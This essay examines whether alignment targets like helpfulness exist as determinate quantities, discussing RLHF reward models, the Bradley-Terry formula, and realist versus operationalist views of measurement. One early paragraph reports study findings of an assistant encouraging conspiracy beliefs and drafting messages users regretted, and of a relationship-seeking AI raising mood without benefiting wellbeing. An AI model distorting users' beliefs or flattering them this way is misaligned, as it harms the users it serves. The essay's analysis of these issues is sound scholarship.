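# Do the targets of AI alignment exist as determinate quantities?

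## What is alignment supposed to be measuring?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with what people want or value, and much of it depends on measurement. Developers train chatbots to be "helpful", companies track "user satisfaction", and researchers publish tests of how well a model's answers match "human values". Each of these phrases names a target, which is what a developer or researcher wants to promote or measure. People can't observe a target directly, so they collect proxies, which are observable stand-ins such as a thumbs-up or a rater's choice between two answers. It is less clear what the proxies stand in for. An answer's helpfulness might exist before anyone rates it, just as a table has a length before anyone measures it. Or the rating, and the decisions behind it, might help determine what helpfulness is.

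Suppose Ruth lent her brother money two years ago and he has not repaid it. She asks an AI assistant what to do, and it drafts a firm message for her to send. She gives the answer a thumbs-up and sends the message. A paid rater, comparing two answers to the same question, picks the firm draft over a gentler one. A family mediator grades the firm draft 2 out of 5 because it leaves the brother no way to reply without losing face. A month later, the brother has repaid half the money and stopped calling, and Ruth says on balance she wishes she had never asked.

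These four readings disagree badly, but that means at least one is faulty only if they all measure the same thing. Ruth's thumbs-up records how the answer struck her within a minute or so. The rater compared drafts, and a bad draft can beat a worse one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that in preference data generally, the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative, and sometimes every answer is wrong. The mediator applied professional standards without knowing the brother. Ruth's later verdict reflects consequences that nobody could have foreseen, some of them due to luck. So the four could be noisy readings of helpfulness or quite good readings of four different things, and we can't tell which from the readings alone.

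Real feedback shows a similar split. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and used a classifier to flag those with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The flagged conversations drew a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. But the share fell well below the baseline where the transcript showed that users had already acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These users expressed regret within the same conversation, so the data don't show how users judge a conversation a month later. Later judgements can also be wrong. Users who had come to believe conspiracy theories with Claude's encouragement mostly went on believing them, and conversations of that kind also scored above the baseline,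 so Ruth could still be just as wrong after a month.

An early and a late reading can differ because they measure different attributes. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial that compared an AI that sought a relationship with its users to one that avoided it. The relationship-seeking AI left users feeling more positive right after a conversation, by about 2.5 percentage points, but did not benefit their psychosocial health. The mood and health readings can both be accurate, but calling both "helpfulness" makes them seem to conflict.

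### From choices to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models on verdicts like the rater's. It is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Post-training also includes newer methods that reward answers a computer can check, as in mathematics. Lambert describes the standard RLHF recipe in three steps.

1. Developers take a model that merely continues text and train it on examples of questions with good answers, until it answers questions.
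2. People compare answers to the same question. From their choices developers fit a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for each question and answer.
3. The assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the third step, no human judges the assistant's answers, and the assistant learns from a prediction of what people like Ruth's rater would choose. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score as the assistant drifts away from the model it started as. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) writes the goal as maximising average reward minus β times a measure of that drift, where β sets the strength of the penalty. One reason for the penalty is to limit overoptimization, in which training optimizes a proxy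 so far that the target stops improving or gets worse.

The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Suppose the firm draft scores 1.5 and the gentle one 0.5. The difference is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 will choose the firm draft. Equal scores give 50 in 100. Developers fit the scores by lowering the average loss over all recorded choices, where the loss for each choice is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the firm draft and 1.31 if the rater chose the gentle one.

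Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, because only the difference enters the formula. The scale therefore has no natural zero, so "twice as helpful" has no meaning on it. The differences do have meaning, because they predict how often raters will prefer one answer to another. If a third draft, a joke, has a score of −0.5, the gentle draft should beat it 73 times in 100, and the firm draft should then beat it 88 times in 100, since σ(2) is about 0.88. Any split of the votes between two answers, short of unanimity, fits some difference in scores, so raters could refute the formula only by comparing at least three answers.

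That prediction rests on assumptions about r. The main one, which Raheja and Pochhi state, is that there exists a reward function that gives every answer to every question a number, and that the differences between these numbers determine the probabilities of people's choices. Preferences must then be transitive, so if raters tend to choose the firm draft over the gentle one and the gentle one over the joke, they also tend to choose the firm draft over the joke. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds the conditions that an answer's score does not depend on what it is compared with, that raters cannot declare a tie, and that all of an answer's qualities, such as safety and usefulness, are combined into one number. There is evidence that people's choices often do not fit these assumptions.

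Even a perfect fit would not settle what the differences in r measure. In the standard setup, they depend on how often raters choose one answer over another, not on how strongly they prefer it. Some developers do ask raters how strong their preference is. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but the developers still reduced each rating to a winner and a loser before training the reward model. The fitted gap therefore grows very large if every rater finds the firm draft slightly better, but it is zero if half the raters love it and half hate it. So r measures agreement among raters at least as much as it measures helpfulness.

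The raters may not be judging the same thing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that RLHF assumes each person has a preference about an answer, the rating task captures it, and pooling the ratings recovers the true signal where people disagree. They point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. A rater who picks the firm draft because Ruth can act on it and a rater who picks the gentle one because it is kinder give different ratings, but they may agree on all the facts.

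### Learning values instead of ratings

Value learning tries to infer what a person or group values from behaviour, choices or statements, rather than just predict ratings. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes what an agent does and estimates the reward function behind it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) explicitly defines the target as a person's true experienced well-being over the whole course of an interaction, which nobody observes directly and which the system has to estimate from behaviour, feedback and language. A reward model succeeds if it predicts raters' choices on fresh comparisons, but a value learner could predict every button Ruth will ever press and still be wrong about what matters to her. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists decide what their models should predict, makes a more general version of this distinction, between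 measuring a concept and predicting a given measurement of it. Because value learning has the more ambitious target, it is also more vulnerable if there turns out to be nothing definite to infer.

The same problem arises when researchers test a model without training it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists four choices behind any test of how well a model reflects a range of human views: the concept to measure, the population it refers to, the observable used as a proxy for the concept, and the metric that compares the model with people. The resulting score measures alignment with a specified population under specified conditions, so calling it a measure of "human values" in general overstates what the test can support.

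### Existence, determinacy and quantity

Asking whether targets "exist as determinate quantities" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether the target exists independently of being measured. Would there be a fact about how helpful Ruth's answer was if nobody had rated it or ever settled how to rate such things? Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) raise this question for terms as different as "boson" and "hospital quality". A target can be independent of measurement and still depend on somebody's mind. A headache, for example, exists only because someone feels it, but it would exist without the doctor's questionnaire.

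A target is determinate if it has one definite answer in every case, whether or not anyone knows the answer. For example, the number of coins in a sealed jar is determinate even if no one has counted them.

An attribute has the structure of a quantity if its differences or ratios are meaningful, as well as its order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of people who rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7. The step from 5 to 6 may not be the same increase in agreement as the step from 6 to 7. Similarly, the mediator's 2 out of 5 is worse than a 3, but the scores may not show how much worse.

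Length meets all three criteria well. A rod has a length before anyone measures it. That length is definite to a fraction of a millimetre, though at the scale of atoms it becomes unclear where the rod ends. And one rod can be twice as long as another.

A man's baldness does not depend on anyone measuring it, but some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Counting their hairs would not help, because no number of hairs marks the boundary. Baldness is a vague attribute that depends on an exact quantity, the number of hairs, and on where on the head they are. A target can therefore be vague even if the facts underneath it are exact.

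The pattern is nearly reversed for a school grade. A pupil has no grade in history until a teacher awards one, so the grade, unlike the knowledge it is supposed to reflect, does not exist independently of the grading. Once the teacher has awarded it, the grade is definite. Grades are also ordered, with A above B and B above C, and schools average them even though nothing guarantees that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to C.

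Helpfulness could follow any of these patterns, or some other one. The firm draft may have affected Ruth's life for better and worse, independently of anyone's rating, while "was it helpful overall?" has no definite answer, because half the money came back and the brother went silent. Helpfulness would then be more like baldness than like length, and a reward model's score of 1.5 for the draft would be more precise than the target itself. Alternatively, raters' choices might fit the Bradley–Terry formula closely even though the scores described only the raters' habits under that particular set of instructions. A good fit is evidence that the choices have a certain structure, but it doesn't show that the structure existed before anyone asked the raters to choose.

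### Three positions

Philosophers of measurement have given competing accounts of what a measurement result is about, and three of them matter here.

Realism is the view that measurement estimates an attribute that exists independently of the method used. On this view, Ruth's thumbs-up, the rater's choice, the mediator's grade and the verdict a month later may all be wrong about how helpful the answer was, each by a different amount. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explicitly adopts "methodological realism", but about stable hidden attributes of AI systems rather than helpfulness to a user.

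Operationalism is the view that a quantity concept means no more than the operations people use to measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman stated the strongest form of this view in 1927. On his account, length measured with a ruler and length measured with timed light pulses are strictly two concepts. Ruth's four readings would then measure four kinds of helpfulness, and none could be used to correct another.

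Constructivism here means the view that human choices partly determine the target, but people can still measure it well or badly. Ernst Mach's discussion of temperature is a forerunner of this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mach held that there is no fact about which thermometer fluid expands most evenly until scientists choose a standard fluid. Similarly, somebody has to decide whether "helpful" covers what happens to Ruth's family over the following month. Once they have decided, a thumbs-up can be an inaccurate measure of helpfulness.

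These positions differ mainly over whether the targets of alignment exist independently, and each allows more than one view on whether those targets are determinate and whether they are quantities. A realist can think that helpfulness is real but vague, and not a quantity. A constructivist can think that a committee with a good enough rulebook could make helpfulness as definite as a school grade.

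## Could helpfulness be a real attribute that ratings estimate?

A realist about helpfulness thinks the firm draft was helpful to some degree before Ruth, the rater or the mediator judged it, and that each of them estimated that degree more or less accurately. Most of the arguments for this view come from philosophers writing about quantities such as length and electric current. Byerly and Lazara (1973), Swoyer (1987) and Trout (1998) defended measurement realism against operationalism and related views, which had dominated the philosophy of measurement from the 1930s to the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their arguments. Realism is now the dominant view in psychological measurement too, and Peterson, in *Methodological empiricism*, also explains this as a reaction against operationalism.

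Realists hold that measurement estimates something "objective", by which they mean only that the attribute doesn't depend on the measurers' beliefs, conventions or method. Something in a person's mind can be objective in this sense, such as a headache or Ruth's anger at her brother.

Self-reports complicate matters because Ruth is measuring herself when she reports how satisfied she is. Her satisfaction surely depends on some of her beliefs, such as her belief that the message will get her money back. A realist can allow that, as long as her satisfaction doesn't depend on how satisfied she believes she is, or on the fact that someone asked. She might press thumbs-up out of habit and realise an hour later that the message had bothered her from the start. But if pressing the button determined how she felt, there was no existing satisfaction for her rating to estimate.

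Helpfulness is a relation between the draft, Ruth and her circumstances, not a state of her mind, and a realist has to say which relation. One candidate is how much better or worse things go for her with the draft than with no answer, judged by what she cares about, whatever the rater thinks. A more cautious realist could accept only comparisons between drafts. The firm draft would then really be more helpful than the gentle one, but neither would have an amount of helpfulness. This view would avoid the psychologist Joel Michell's objection that psychologists assign numbers to attributes without checking that those attributes have the structure of a quantity.

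### Error, progress and agreement

Scientists try to reduce measurement error. Realists argue that this would make little sense if a quantity had no value apart from the measurement procedure, because there would be no true value for a reading to differ from. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, make the same argument about statistical models. Suppose a researcher fits a model to test scores and concludes that John is more intelligent than Jane. The model also implies some probability that this ranking is wrong, and the ranking can only be wrong if John and Jane have a true order. Borsboom and his colleagues quote the psychologist Samuel Messick: "One must be an ontological realist in order to be an epistemological fallibilist." In other words, nobody can be mistaken unless there is something to be mistaken about. By the same argument,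 a developer who calls the firm draft's score of 1.5 an estimate assumes that the draft has a true value, which the score may not match.

That something may be less than the realist hopes for, though. A rater who misreads the question and picks the gentle draft by accident has made a mistake, but perhaps only by the standard of the developer's written instructions, as a player can break the rules of an invented game. And the true score behind the estimate of 1.5 could be the score the developer would get from endless comparisons by the same kind of rater. That score is a fact about raters, and it would exist even if the wrong things impressed all of them.

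Borsboom and colleagues reply that if "true" just means "fits perfectly", researchers can no longer distinguish models that fit equally well. A model with one hidden attribute and a model with two can predict the same data, and on this reading it makes no difference which one a researcher assumes. That is a problem for a developer who wants to know what the choices are about, though not for one who only wants to predict them.

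The realist does better with a different sort of mistake. Suppose the instructions don't mention saving face, the rater follows them exactly, and the mediator says the rater still got it wrong. Most people would understand that criticism, and the realist can explain it by saying that the instructions were meant to capture something and left part of it out. A strict operationalist has to say that the mediator is talking about a different quantity.

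Realists also point out that instruments improve. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how people came to trust the thermometer over touch. At first, they trusted mercury columns because the readings roughly agreed with what they felt. But observers agreed closely on the readings, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands. By then, people could use the thermometer to correct the sense they had first checked it against. For example, *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) notes that caves are warmer in summer than in winter, although they feel the opposite.

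Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar change in how psychologists treated Alfred Binet's intelligence test. Psychologists first valued the test because its results tended to agree with schoolteachers' assessments. Later, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would trust the test and ask what had distorted the teachers' judgement.

A developer who replaces thumbs-ups with mediators' grades would like to claim that the measurement has improved, as it did with thermometers. If mediators agreed with each other more than users do, that would match one step in the thermometer's history. A counterpart to the melting points is harder to find. The nearest is probably a set of paraphrases, which should score about the same for helpfulness. But they should also score about the same for accuracy, so equal scores wouldn't show which of the two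 the grades measure. The kinetic theory has no counterpart at all. The developer would therefore have trouble telling a better measure of helpfulness from a good measure of something else, such as professional tact.

Swoyer and Trout add that different procedures often give similar results, which is easy to explain if the procedures respond to the same facts. Isaac's main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole (a standard amount of a substance). Jean Perrin calculated it from the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan used drops of oil to measure the charge of one electron, then divided the charge of a mole of electrons by that figure. They arrived at similar values, even though the jittering that Perrin used as evidence was only a source of noise in Millikan's experiment.

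Another of Isaac's examples is closer to ratings. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz asked people to match colours and worked out from their matches how sensitive the eye's receptors are to different wavelengths. Twentieth-century physiologists recorded nerve signals from animal retinas, including those of cows, and got very similar curves. So people's judgements can measure something real even when people know nothing about it.

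To show that helpfulness ratings estimate a real attribute, researchers would need a match of that kind between independent methods. One group could score drafts from raters' comparisons, while another group, who had never seen the ratings, scored the same drafts by what happened to the people who sent them. Agreement among raters is weaker evidence because raters can share a bias. If users and paid raters both like confident prose, they will agree in rating confident answers highly even when those answers don't help anyone.

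Finally, people who build instruments rely on assumptions about what causes what. Trout's example is the ammeter, which works because a given current tends to deflect the needle by a given angle, so a different current would have produced a different reading. Realists infer that the current comes before the procedure for measuring it. People who design rating tasks also make causal assumptions. They might give raters more time or let them look up facts because they assume that the quality of an answer affects the rating through the rater's understanding. But accuracy and clarity could each affect ratings this way even if no single attribute called helpfulness does.

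### What would have to cause what

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden use this causal idea to define validity in *The concept of validity* (2004). They call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test's results. Many other theorists call a test valid if the evidence supports a particular use of its scores, which people can often establish without deciding whether the attribute exists. Borsboom complains in *Measuring the Mind* (2005) that these theorists' concept has drifted away from what working researchers mean when they ask whether a test is valid.

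On the causal definition, correlating with an attribute is not enough to measure it. A barometer predicts storms because air pressure moves its needle and also helps bring on storms, but it measures pressure.

This rules out one natural reading of "helpful", in which the helpfulness of the firm draft is how things turned out, with half the money back and a brother who has stopped calling. Ruth pressed thumbs-up before any of that happened, and later events can't cause earlier clicks. Her thumbs-up could still predict the outcome, but only because the wording of the draft affected both, as air pressure affects both a barometer and the weather.

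For Ruth's thumbs-up to be valid in the causal sense, the draft must already be helpful, to some degree, when she reads it. The best candidate for this helpfulness is a tendency to make things go better for someone in her position, which the draft could have before anyone uses it, just as sugar is soluble before anyone drops it in tea. If two drafts differed in this tendency, Ruth would notice signs of the difference and rate them accordingly. But she responds directly to the wording, so the realist has to treat the wording and the tendency that depends on it as a single cause of her rating.

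Researchers could test that chain by taking an answer that tells Ruth how long she has to bring a claim in court and changing the number of years so that it is wrong. This makes the answer less helpful and changes almost nothing else about it. If raters who don't know the law score both versions the same, the difference in helpfulness hasn't affected their ratings. Researchers could also pad the correct version with polite filler. If its score rises, the raters are responding to length or politeness. Ratings might do well on such tests for recipes and badly for legal advice, so researchers would need to judge their validity separately for each kind of request.

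Most ratings probably respond to both helpfulness and other things. Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to state a test's degree of validity rather than declare the test valid, and they showed how to estimate rough limits for that degree. Suppose helpfulness is by definition unrelated to length, but ratings have a correlation of 0.40 with length. Squaring the correlation gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in ratings is irrelevant to helpfulness, and at most 84% reflects it. Suppose ratings also have a correlation of 0.60 with another, imperfect sign of helpfulness. Squaring that correlation gives a lower limit of 36% for the share that reflects helpfulness. This lower limit is tentative because the other sign might share some of the ratings' faults.

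### Causes and ingredients

Researchers who combine several indicators of an attribute can model causation in either direction. In a reflective model, a latent variable causes the indicators. Borsboom and colleagues give the example of dominance, which makes people more inclined to agree that they would make good military leaders and that they try to control others. In a formative model, the indicators make up the construct. Socioeconomic status, for instance, combines income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise increases someone's status rather than resulting from it.

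The two models also differ in what they imply about data. If dominance is all that links the answers to a questionnaire, then among equally dominant people, the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another. The parts of an index of socioeconomic status, however, can be related in any way or not at all. Realism fits naturally with reflective models, because an attribute has to exist to cause anything. A formative index can be useful even if nobody has shown that it stands for anything beyond its parts.

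Which model fits helpfulness depends on the indicators. Accuracy, clarity and tact look like ingredients of helpfulness. Correcting a wrong date in a letter makes the letter more helpful by making it more accurate, rather than the reverse. Three raters' scores look like effects of helpfulness, since improving the letter should raise all three. A realist can combine the two models by saying that the ingredients determine how helpful the letter is, and that its helpfulness then influences the ratings.

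The middle of that chain is doubtful. Raters might respond separately to accuracy, clarity and tact, and not to a single attribute that combines them. Borsboom (2006) raises a similar problem for the Big Five, the broad dimensions, such as extraversion, that many psychologists use to describe personality. If researchers obtain these dimensions by principal component analysis, which computes weighted sums of test scores, the dimensions can't have caused those scores. Similarly, an overall helpfulness score that a developer computes from ratings of accuracy, clarity and tact can't have caused those ratings.

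Combining accuracy, tact and other qualities into a single degree of helpfulness also requires weights. Researchers can weight the parts of socioeconomic status by how well they predict an outcome such as health. For helpfulness, the weights that best predict whether Ruth gets her money back presumably differ from those that best predict whether her brother calls. A realist can answer that Ruth's own priorities fix the weights, and that those priorities are facts about her whatever a rater thinks. That is a good answer if she had such priorities before anyone asked. If she didn't, the draft could have a real degree of accuracy and a real degree of tact but no single degree of helpfulness for the ratings to estimate.

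Satisfaction fits the reflective model better. A satisfied user is more likely to press thumbs-up, leave a kind comment and come back, and one feeling could explain all of these. But a company that averages star ratings, return visits and complaints into a "satisfaction index" has built a formative measure with the same name. People also come back out of habit, so the index could rise while the feeling stays the same.

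Even a good reflective model of satisfaction might not apply to Ruth as an individual. The standard models explain differences between people, and Borsboom and colleagues argue that they don't show what an attribute does within one person. Height has the same effect between people and within one person, since Einstein in platform shoes could reach a high shelf just as a taller man could. Nobody has shown this for intelligence, and a model that fits a population may not fit most of its members. In a later exchange, Weinberger objected that a latent variable has to be a cause within a person if it is a cause at all. Borsboom's reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits this argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models. This matters to a developer because a questionnaire might separate contented customers from discontented ones very well but fail to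 register how a change in the assistant's answers affects any one of them.

### From a test that works to a thing that exists

Cronbach and Meehl describe construct validation as a method for testers who want to measure an attribute but have no criterion they accept as fully adequate. The testers work out what the attribute should and shouldn't be related to, and then check. In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam, and 0.45 with how tense their fraternity brothers think they are. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or the sweating might reflect academic ambition. But the scores are almost unrelated to social class and career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl think a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, the web of laws that connects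 it to other constructs and to observations.

A network for helpfulness might include the testable predictions that people who get a helpful answer are less likely to ask the same question again, that experts approve of it, and that flattery does little to raise its score. However, Cronbach and Meehl argue that public validation is impossible unless the people who use a construct accept substantially the same network. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that persuades one of them that a test measures aggressiveness can persuade the other that it doesn't. The same problem arises if some raters take "helpful" to mean informative and others take it to mean emotionally supportive. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, so nobody knows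 how valid many popular measures are.

When a measure passes, some psychologists have inferred that the attribute exists. Charles Spearman (1904) found that children who judged pitch accurately also tended to judge brightness and weight accurately, and he concluded that general intelligence was real. McCrae and John (1992) argued that the Big Five are real because scores stay fairly stable over time and predict what happens in people's lives, which would be hard to explain if the traits were fictions. These are inferences to the best explanation. A real attribute would explain the measure's success better than any rival explanation, so the attribute probably exists. A developer could similarly argue that assistants trained on ratings have been useful even for questions that no rater saw, which would be surprising if the ratings didn't track helpfulness.

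Cronbach and Meehl, however, thought that anyone who treats a statistical factor as a "real dimension" takes on a substantial burden of proof. In their view, researchers can at best adopt a construct, never demonstrate that it is correct.

A good statistical fit does not meet that burden. The Rasch model, common in educational testing, gives the probability of a right answer as σ(ability − difficulty). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a person and a question in place of two answers. *Psychometric Entities*, an article on the Rasch model, treats reasonable fit as an empirical foundation for something "real", such as an ability. But Borsboom and colleagues cite Wood's (1978) demonstration that coin tosses fit the Rasch model perfectly if researchers treat each toss as an answer to a question. With fair coins, ability always equals difficulty, and σ(0) is 0.5. Raters who tossed a coin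 for every comparison would also fit the Bradley–Terry model, with the same score for every answer.

A model's fit to the data also doesn't show what form the attribute takes. Five dimensions on which people differ by degree, such as the Big Five personality traits, can produce the same averages and correlations as six distinct types of person, so the data that psychologists usually analyse can't distinguish the two.

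The realist can reply that Spearman, McCrae and John had more evidence than model fit. Personality scores are fairly stable and predict other things, whereas someone who tosses many heads on Monday is no more likely to do so on Tuesday. This is a fair reply to the coin example, but it doesn't establish which attribute the scores measure. Raters who simply preferred longer answers would also produce stable scores that predicted their next choices. If assistants trained on ratings are useful, that could be because raters reward several real attributes, such as accuracy, clarity and obedience to instructions. The success of RLHF is therefore decent evidence that ratings depend on something real in the answers, but much weaker evidence that they measure a single attribute or that this attribute is helpfulness.

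Hasok Chang and Bas van Fraassen raise a more general objection, which Isaac describes and then answers. To check that the fluid in a thermometer expands evenly with temperature, scientists would need to know the temperature by some other means. As van Fraassen points out, the people who built the first thermometer had no other thermometer to check it against. Scientists can make their readings and theories cohere, but they can't compare a reading directly with the true value.

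Isaac grants this, but replies that human interests and shared theory can't explain why procedures with different theoretical assumptions converge on the same precise number, so the world must contribute something. He claims only that such numbers mark "fixed points", stable features of the world that scientists may still describe wrongly. This argument supports realism about temperature more than realism about helpfulness. Isaac counts a procedure as measurement only if the distances between its values are meaningful, and a thumbs-up only sorts answers, while a single choice between answers only ranks them. Scores fitted to many choices do have meaningful differences, but realists would still need a procedure that doesn't rely on raters to produce the same differences.

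### Attributes of systems and attributes of users

Some researchers now assume realism when they measure AI, but mostly about the systems themselves. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, by Elija Perrier, adopts a "methodological realism" that counts a measurement model's consistent and predictive results as evidence that a hidden attribute such as capability is real. Psychologists made the same inference about intelligence. Perrier lists user satisfaction scores among the indirect measures of a system, so Ruth's satisfaction would be evidence about the assistant rather than the thing to measure. Perrier also states that what AI is depends on how people choose to measure it. This is hard to reconcile with realism, unless Perrier means only that people's knowledge of AI depends on their methods.

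Realism is easier to test for AI systems than for users. Psychometricians sometimes explain a person's probability of giving an answer by imagining that they ask the same question many times, brainwashing the person in between so that each attempt is fresh. Borsboom and colleagues point out that nobody can check such an assumption. But an evaluator can come close to running this experiment on an AI model whose weights stay fixed, by starting a new conversation each time. The evaluator could establish that the model has a stable tendency to write firm messages, but might still not know whether firm messages help people in Ruth's position.

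## Could helpfulness be nothing more than the result of a test?

A developer who can't show that ratings track a single attribute called helpfulness could stop claiming that they do. Under an operationalist definition, "helpful" would mean "scores well with these raters under these instructions", and nobody would have to identify an underlying attribute that the score measures.

Percy Bridgman, the Harvard physicist who gave operationalism its classic statement, had practical reasons for it. He reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to invent new ways to measure them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Hasok Chang connects this experience with Bridgman's worry about concepts that nobody has a way to measure. Einstein also influenced him. Physicists had assumed that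 two distant events either happen at the same time or don't. Einstein pointed out that judging this takes a procedure, such as sending light from each event to a point midway between them, and that the answer depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman thought physicists could have left room for this discovery if they had looked at what they did when they called events simultaneous.

### Rods and light beams

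In *The logic of modern physics*, Bridgman (1927) took length as his main example. To measure a house lot, someone lays a rod along it end over end and counts the rod lengths. For a large piece of land, a surveyor measures one base line with a tape, sights distant points from both ends of the line, and calculates the distances from the angles. The angles are between beams of light, so this method requires assumptions that the rod method doesn't, such as that light travels in straight lines. Bridgman called the first concept of length "tactual" and the second "optical", and wrote that "strictly there should be a separate name" for each set of operations.

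Bridgman did allow one name for both, provided that the two procedures agree within experimental error wherever people can carry out both. Even then he thought the shared name was only a convenience, because more accurate instruments might one day show a difference. Nobody can lay rods to a star, so nobody can check the agreement at that distance. He concluded that giving the distance to a remote star is a different kind of statement from saying that a goal post is 100 metres away.

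### Intelligence and anger

The psychologist Edwin Boring had said something similar about intelligence four years earlier. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), he settled for a narrow definition of intelligence as "what the tests test." The journalist Walter Lippmann was attacking the tests at the time, and warned in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922) that people easily mistake an intelligence test for something like a foot rule because its results are numbers.

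Boring offered that sentence, which became a slogan, as a starting definition for psychologists to use until further observation allowed them to extend it. He also used it to limit what the tests could show. The army had competent surgeons with low scores, which didn't puzzle Boring, since the tests measured one capacity and surgery also requires others. But in the same article he called intelligence a "common factor" in many abilities and compared it to the power of a machine. A common factor that explains why several tests correlate is more than a score on any of them.

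Boring's student S. S. Stevens turned operationalism into a programme for psychology in two papers of 1935. He promised a "revolution that will put an end to the possibility of revolutions", although Verhaegh, in *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, traces that phrase to Boring's comments on the drafts. But Stevens expected evidence to improve operational definitions, which suggests, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that he thought psychological attributes exist independently of those definitions. Edward Tolman, another early operationalist, measured a rat's hunger by the time since its last feeding because he needed something he could control in an experiment. He didn't deny that hunger is a feeling.

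Psychology students still learn a version of operationism. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, gives the example of a researcher who can't measure anger directly, so measures loudness of voice or blood pressure instead and calls these the operational definitions of anger. On the strict reading, anger in that study is nothing more than a loud voice. The methodological reading, which is closer to Stevens, is that the researcher has decided to treat a loud voice as a sign of anger for now. A realist can accept the methodological reading without giving up any part of realism.

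### Four kinds of helpfulness

On the strict reading, the four verdicts on Ruth's firm draft don't conflict, because each is about a different property. If a developer finds that thumbs-ups and later verdicts usually go together, the developer has discovered a correlation between two separate properties, like the one between people's height and weight.

The developer can check whether two measures of helpfulness meet Bridgman's condition for sharing a name. Suppose the developer collects both thumbs-ups and verdicts a month later for 500 answers about recipes and 500 about family quarrels. If the two measures nearly always agree for recipes but agree little more often than chance for quarrels, Bridgman would let the developer use one word for both only when talking about recipes. If the developer has only thumbs-ups for legal questions, treating them as evidence of how users will feel in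 a month assumes an agreement that hasn't been checked, much like applying the concept of length defined by measuring rods to the distances of stars. A reward model constantly extrapolates in this way, because it scores answers that nobody has judged.

This is a good practice for reporting results. A developer can defend the claim "Raters chose the firm draft 73 times in 100" without implying that anyone knows what happened to Ruth and her brother. But the developer has trouble once they want to claim anything more.

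### What a strict operationalist can't say

The philosopher Donald Gillies objected in 1972 that a procedure can't mismeasure a concept it defines. Any answer Ruth gives a thumbs-up has thumbs-up helpfulness by definition, so there is no point in asking whether her thumbs-up is a valid measure of it. A developer could still check precision by showing raters the same two drafts twice and counting how often they change their minds, but raters who consistently preferred longer drafts would also pass. In *Rating scales institutionalise a network of logical errors and conceptual problems*, Uher makes the broader criticism that psychologists fail to distinguish the things they study from their means of studying them, and lists the logical errors of operationalism among the related problems.

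Improvements to the test are hard to describe for the same reason. If the developer adds a line to the raters' instructions about saving face, a strict operationalist has to say that the developer has replaced one concept with another. The new concept may be more convenient, but it can't be closer to what the old one was supposed to capture.

Defining concepts by procedures also multiplies them. The philosopher Carl Hempel argued that Bridgman's caution would produce endless concepts of length and temperature, when science aims at a simple and unified account. Concepts of helpfulness would multiply even faster, since a new sentence in the rating instructions or a new button layout makes a new procedure. *Operationism again* argues that even one person who uses one ruler at two different times has two concepts, unless length is something apart from the operation of measuring it. If helpfulness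 is nothing apart from the rating procedure, a developer couldn't even average two ratings by the same rater as ratings of one thing. Bridgman answered that nobody should assume that different procedures measure the same thing until someone has demonstrated it. That is a fair requirement, but even after such a demonstration, a strict operationalist has no way to say that the procedures measure the same thing.

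It is also unclear what counts as an operation. A rater reads two drafts, thinks about which is more helpful, and clicks. If the thinking is part of the operation, the definition of "helpful" contains the rater's own idea of helpfulness, and raters with different ideas are carrying out different operations. If only the click counts, a rater who clicks at random performs the same operation as one who reads carefully. The physicist Henry Margenau posed this dilemma for operationalism in general. Operationalism is trivial if operations include mental ones and too restrictive if all operations must take place in a laboratory. Bridgman admitted late in life that he had never really analysed what makes an operation suitable.

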